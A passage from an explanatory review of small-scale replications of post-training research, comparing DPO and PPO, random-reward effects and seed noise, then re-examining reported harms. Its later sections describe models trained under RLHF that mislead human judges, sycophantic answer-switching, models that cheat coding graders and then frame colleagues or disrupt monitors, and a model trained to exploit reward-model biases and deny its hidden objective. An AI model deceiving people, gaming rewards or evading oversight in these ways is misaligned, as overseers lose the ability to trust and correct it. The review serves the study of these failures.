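Real preference data has a milder form of the same problem when another model wrote the answers. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions, then trained it separately with PPO and DPO on a safety dataset whose answers it hadn't written. PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on that fine-tuned model, using new answers labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. Most of the safety gap therefore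 came from the data rather than the algorithm. PPO's answers still scored higher for helpfulness on the dataset's own evaluation model.

The coding results depended on model size. The table shows the share of introductory problems that three sizes of Code Llama solved within five attempts. In the iterative DPO runs, the model wrote its own solutions and software tests labelled them.

| Policy | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
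|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone, but at 34 billion it gained 5.8 points, so a faithful replication at the smaller size would have found no gain. Larger models may not benefit more from preference training, however, since Hou and colleagues found that gains from a learned reward shrank as the policy grew.

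A DPO model implies a score for every answer. Huang and colleagues tested those scores on the same held-out pairs as their ordinary reward models and found DPO's scores less accurate at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspect this is because a reward model can change its score easily through its small final layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

### How much comes from the data, the algorithm and the reward model

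*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed one part of the process at a time. It started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and averaged the model's scores on 11 benchmarks. It then repeated the main steps with Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| DPO on the best preference data | 61.0 | 64.1 |
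| PPO, reward model the same size as the policy | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| Same, with more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

(One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but the published scores show the opposite.)

The choice of preference data mattered most. Across 14 datasets, DPO averages ranged from 51.5, below the starting model, to 61.0. The worst result came from Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best came from UltraFeedback, a set of 60,908 pairs in which an AI rated several qualities of each answer separately. Dataset size didn't explain the ranking, since HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labelled pairs did as well as Anthropic's 158,530.

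PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average when both used the same data. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The difference was 1.2 points with UltraFeedback data and 0.1 with Anthropic's comparisons, so a laboratory that used Anthropic's data would probably have seen no difference.

Improving the reward model helped surprisingly little. Increasing it from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's average score by 0.6 points, mostly because the policy's score on grade-school maths rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of data raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. Malik and colleagues later also found that reward models' benchmark scores predict PPO results poorly.

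New training prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models and prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set, the best policy scored 62% on that benchmark, up from 46% before preference training. A general mixture with more maths and coding prompts lowered the average score, drastically for Llama 3.

Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The ranking partly reflects how widely they varied each factor, since they compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms. Still, replacing Anthropic's comparisons with the same number of UltraFeedback pairs added 3.2 points under DPO and 4.3 under PPO, several times the gain from switching algorithms. A small laboratory with the resources for only one improvement should look for better pairs before building a PPO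 system.

The final scores of the Allen Institute's later Tülu 3 models can't confirm this ranking, because they combine the effects of new preference data and verifiable rewards.

### Random rewards that raise maths scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic graders, reports that this raised the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. A laboratory that tested only rewards for correct answers would have credited the whole gain to learning from them, although random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, produced almost three-quarters as much.

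The effect didn't carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models, which improved little or got worse. Most of the Qwen gain also disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American maths competition.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to PPO's limit on the probability ratio, which GRPO shares. Without that limit, the pushes towards and away from each answer ought to cancel. With a limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Training could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems by writing code, which helps it solve them.

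Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that could not have been in the models' training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesizing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

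Chen, Li and colleagues dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They calculate that the limit's direct effect is too small to teach a model anything, although it makes answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to explain by memorised Qwen answers. But their tests also rely mainly on MATH-500, and they acknowledge that Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

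The newest work, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), suggests why the results conflict. When two starting models were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. The prompt also mattered, since training OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects with and without a maths instruction. Random updates can evidently reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt has already brought out, and the amount of such behaviour depends on the model.

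The cause is still unknown, but whatever it is, a laboratory that reports a gain on one family of models should also run a random-reward control, try another family and use a test newer than the model. For preference training, a comparable control would be a reward model trained on shuffled labels.

### Gains smaller than the noise

A model that samples its answers gets a different score each time it takes a test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by repeating maths tests with different seeds. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on small tests like this had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeats. Changing the hardware moved AIME scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

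The team then retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on AIME. Several had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. That starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on maths benchmarks for their three models, but in the retest the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, not significantly better than the starting model. Of the models trained from this starting point, only DeepScaleR showed clear gains across benchmarks. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 edition, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

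Reinforcement learning did much more for models that hadn't yet learned from another model's solutions. Oat-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the base model. But on the 2025 AIME it scored 8.8%, and the base model scored 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore show that reinforcement learning can work, but that its gains depend on the starting model and often don't extend to newer tests.

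They varied only the seeds used in testing, but results can also differ between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three training seeds for each of three coding setups. The standard deviation in the share of problems solved was 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less at 32 billion. At 7 billion, the setups ranked in the same order with every seed, so a small laboratory could have found that ranking too.

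*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed across three runs of the same 35-billion-parameter fine-tuning setup made a bigger difference than any change to the data or recipe that the project tried. The language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied, so a replication can be reliable on one measure but not on another. Huang and colleagues likewise found that reward model accuracy barely changed between seeds, while half of the smallest policies collapsed. Repeated runs can establish which method is better at one compute budget, but Khatri and colleagues saw the ranking of methods change as compute grew.

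## Small replications of the published side effects

Papers have also reported harms from post-training, and several teams have tried to reproduce those harms with open models and small budgets. An open reproduction matched the direction and trend of OpenAI's summarisation gains, but attempts to reproduce the harms have had more mixed results. In some cases the replicators and the original researchers still disagree about what the experiment showed.

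### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find a model's mistakes harder to spot after RLHF. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The team ran PPO twice, first with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and then with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences.

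In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The team chose this check because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The programming result therefore depends on an automatic check that imitates human judging, not on a learned reward model.

Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer and the passage available to them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as right.

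| Setup | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3% are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. As a control, the team trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their false-positive rates rose much less, which suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the harm.

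In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the reading experiment with the published code. Using the general reward model, they first reproduced its basic pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and even the published starting policy answered B in 88.5% of cases.

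The code had cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. When the team showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input did not include the story. A policy that answered the remaining 12% to 14% correctly and guessed on the rest would score only 56% or 57%. It could gain little by reading more carefully, but it could still earn reward by arguing more persuasively.

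Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average story contains, so Chandna and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy argue before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, and they don't explain the difference.)

### What the re-examination leaves open

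The repaired run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompting with the original shortened stories and uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not come back. Unless that difference is ordinary variation between runs, truncation alone can't explain the original result, and the change of model or prompting must also matter. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their own test contradicts this.

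The re-examination's definition is also narrower than the claim in dispute. Wen and colleagues mainly argued that people accepted more wrong answers while correctness stayed about the same. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat could have that effect. The re-examination included no human judges, so it can't show whether its policies misled anyone.

Even the repaired policy might make its remaining errors more convincing. Suppose people accept 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the general-reward experiment. If the share of wrong answers falls from 51% to 28%, then out of every 100 answers, people accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after. They would accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

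Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups. Each run used eight A100 chips for about three days (roughly 580 GPU-hours), and they could run only one at a time. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not retrain the programming policy, so their findings cast doubt on the 18.3-point increase but do not refute it.

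The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate supervisors who don't have time to check a long article. They defended truncation as common in popular training software and at companies that can't afford long inputs. They also still describe the effect as unintended, although they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, so that choice was not entirely hidden. But the human judges had the passage and could look up a suspicious quotation even in three minutes. The reward model could not, so it was a poor imitation of even a hurried supervisor. The human study remains good evidence that a policy trained under these conditions can fool people, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in which both models receive the information they need. Neither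 side disputes the broader risk that training on approval rewards pleasing answers, which OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had already shown in practice.

### Whether pretrained models are already sycophantic

In 2022, Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, described a user's views to a model and then asked it a question on which people disagree. Anthropic's large pretrained models usually gave the answer that matched the user's view, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. If that holds generally, a developer can't prevent sycophancy just by improving the preference data.

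The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in 2023 and found almost no sycophancy in the pretrained ones. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and random guessing between two answers would give 50%. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly tended to agree with users.

Perez counted how often the agreeing answer was the more likely one, whereas nostalgebraist averaged its probability, but switching to Perez's measure made little difference. The prompts in the two tests also ended differently. With Anthropic's ending, davinci's agreement rose to 56.7%, but the newer davinci-002's fell from 53.5% to 52.6%. Some readers suspected that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not. The remaining explanation is a difference between the companies' models, most likely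 in their pretraining data. Outsiders can't test this because Anthropic has not released its models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked at 13 open checkpoints, from pretrained models to their released descendants. They argue that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, mixes up two things: how strongly a suggestion affects the model and how firmly the model held its answer. For a model's original answer $a$ and a suggested answer $x$, they define the push of a suggestion $s$ as

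$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}-\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{p(x\mid s)}.$$

The first term is the original answer's lead without the suggestion, and the second is its lead with the suggestion. Suppose a pretrained model's answer leads by 1 and a tuned model's by 5, and "I think the answer is B" pushes both by 2. Only the pretrained model changes its answer, although the suggestion affected both equally. Post-training multiplied the original answers' leads by a factor of about two to 20, so a tuned model can look more independent than it is.

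The team found two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this effect was priming, since merely mentioning an option had between half and all of the professor's effect. The second behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three pretrained models that the team could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the highest confidence.

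This second behaviour already appears after supervised fine-tuning. Among the Tülu 3 models, the fine-tuned version gave way most often and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every stage. A finished assistant's sycophancy therefore does not always come from its preference training.

Yao and colleagues think the distinction explains much of the disagreement in earlier research. It doesn't settle the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, because both measured agreement with views stated before the question. A push of 1 would raise the probability of an evenly balanced answer from 50% to 73%, far above davinci's 54%. One possible reason for the gap is that "I think the answer is B" primes the letter B, whereas a description of the user's views names no option. Results for objections also differ between studies. Genadi and colleagues found that pretrained models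 with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time. The conversations in the 13-checkpoint study had only two turns, and the team read only the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

### Reward hacking and wider misalignment

The next case uses verifiable rewards instead of human feedback. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with automatic graders that the models could cheat. The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow bad habit spreads to wider bad behaviour.

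Anthropic has not published its training software, its coding tasks or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models: two versions of Olmo 3, with about 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. In one setting, they described the graders' weaknesses in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they taught the model about the weaknesses beforehand, using roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. They also accidentally ran a combination of the two settings.

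With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat at most strengths of the KL penalty. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. All four learned to cheat in the combined setting. The wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows how often some of the cheating models misbehaved on each test.

| Model and setting | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions | Reported average |
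|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

One test accounts for most of the Olmo averages, and changing only the seed moved the 7-billion-parameter model's result on that test by 26 points. A control run of that model, with cheating disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so its increase in misalignment is less certain than the larger model's. The synthetic documents raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

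Golechha and colleagues also changed the tests. They found that some of the original AI judges counted gibberish, or a reply such as "I do not have goals", as misaligned, so they replaced the judges with a single stricter one. They also dropped two of the six tests, but the reported averages equal the sum of the four remaining results divided by six, so the dropped tests apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise the first row's average from 12.8% to 19%. Comparing the reported averages with Anthropic's would therefore understate how much of the effect the team reproduced.

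Unexpectedly, runs with a stronger KL penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. They also showed less misalignment, although tests that rely on that reasoning may have missed some of it. The team compared only a few runs and doesn't claim that the penalty caused either difference.

Anthropic also reported that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, prevents the wider misalignment. In the open reproduction, runs with such prompts had the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests. Each prompt had only one run, and all of these runs used a KL penalty, so the results fail to confirm the remedy more than they count against it.

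Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the synthetic documents and used a wider variety of coding tasks. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a larger open model. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks. But they scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi also sometimes failed before training. Both models can become misaligned, since they did after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. The missing documents might explain the result, because a model may learn from them to treat cheating as part of a bad character. Training might also have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi, which was harder to train.

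### A replication with the original materials

Anthropic's replication of its auditing game went more smoothly. In the original project, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to uncover the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model.

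The team started with the same synthetic documents, which describe 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations. They then replaced the original reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of high- and low-reward answers. The model learned to exploit these biases, including five that the team had left out of the DPO data. Fine-tuning on the high-reward answers alone generalised less well. A further round of DPO taught the model to deny its objective.

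The main behaviour therefore appeared again with a different model and a different algorithm. But the team had the original documents and trained for the behaviour directly, so the replication doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces hidden objectives.

Even in this replication, the auditing results did not fully carry over. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation had revealed its hidden objective in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. In the new model, both rates were close to zero, with 100 samples each. The first drop could be chance, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no hits in 100 samples about 30% of the time. The second is far too large to be chance. An auditing method that works on one version of a model can therefore fail on a close copy, possibly because the copy learned to hide its objective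 more thoroughly.

### Causes of disagreement and the role of scale

The evidence for each possible cause varies between cases.

| Cause | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs or missing inputs | Misleading answers in the reading task | Strong for accuracy, untested for human judgments |
| Different starting models | Sycophancy before post-training | Likely, since changing the prompt and measure made little difference |
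| | Misleading answers in the reading task | Possible, but the new prompting is an alternative |
| Missing training details | Reward hacking and misalignment | Plausible, but outsiders can't test it |
| Changed evaluation | Reward hacking and misalignment | Certain to affect the rates, by an unknown amount |
| Scale | Sycophancy before post-training | Tested directly, with conflicting results |

Only the sycophancy research tests the effect of scale in any depth, by comparing several sizes of the same models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) evaluated Google's PaLM models on opinion questions from Perez's tests. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it further at every size. A laboratory that could run only the smallest model would have missed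 most of this growth. But nostalgebraist found no such trend across several sizes of OpenAI's pretrained models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study with models of up to 72 billion parameters. A suggestion pushed models of every size by a similar amount, and post-training made them firmer by a similar factor. But the questions had known answers, and the suggestions named an option. A larger model may be better at inferring a person's answer from a description of them, which would help it agree on PaLM's opinion questions but make no difference when the user just says "B". Yao and colleagues don't report how size affects a model's tendency to give way to an objection, which is the behaviour they trace to post-training.

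The other cases provide much less evidence about scale. Wen and colleagues trained only 7-billion-parameter policies, and the re-examination didn't compare sizes either. In the reward-hacking reproduction, the larger Olmo model was more misaligned than the smaller one when the prompt described the weaknesses (6.4% against about 4%), but less misaligned when the models learned about the weaknesses from documents. No outside team has trained a frontier-sized model with Anthropic's methods, so it is still unknown whether one would show the stronger effect that Anthropic reported.
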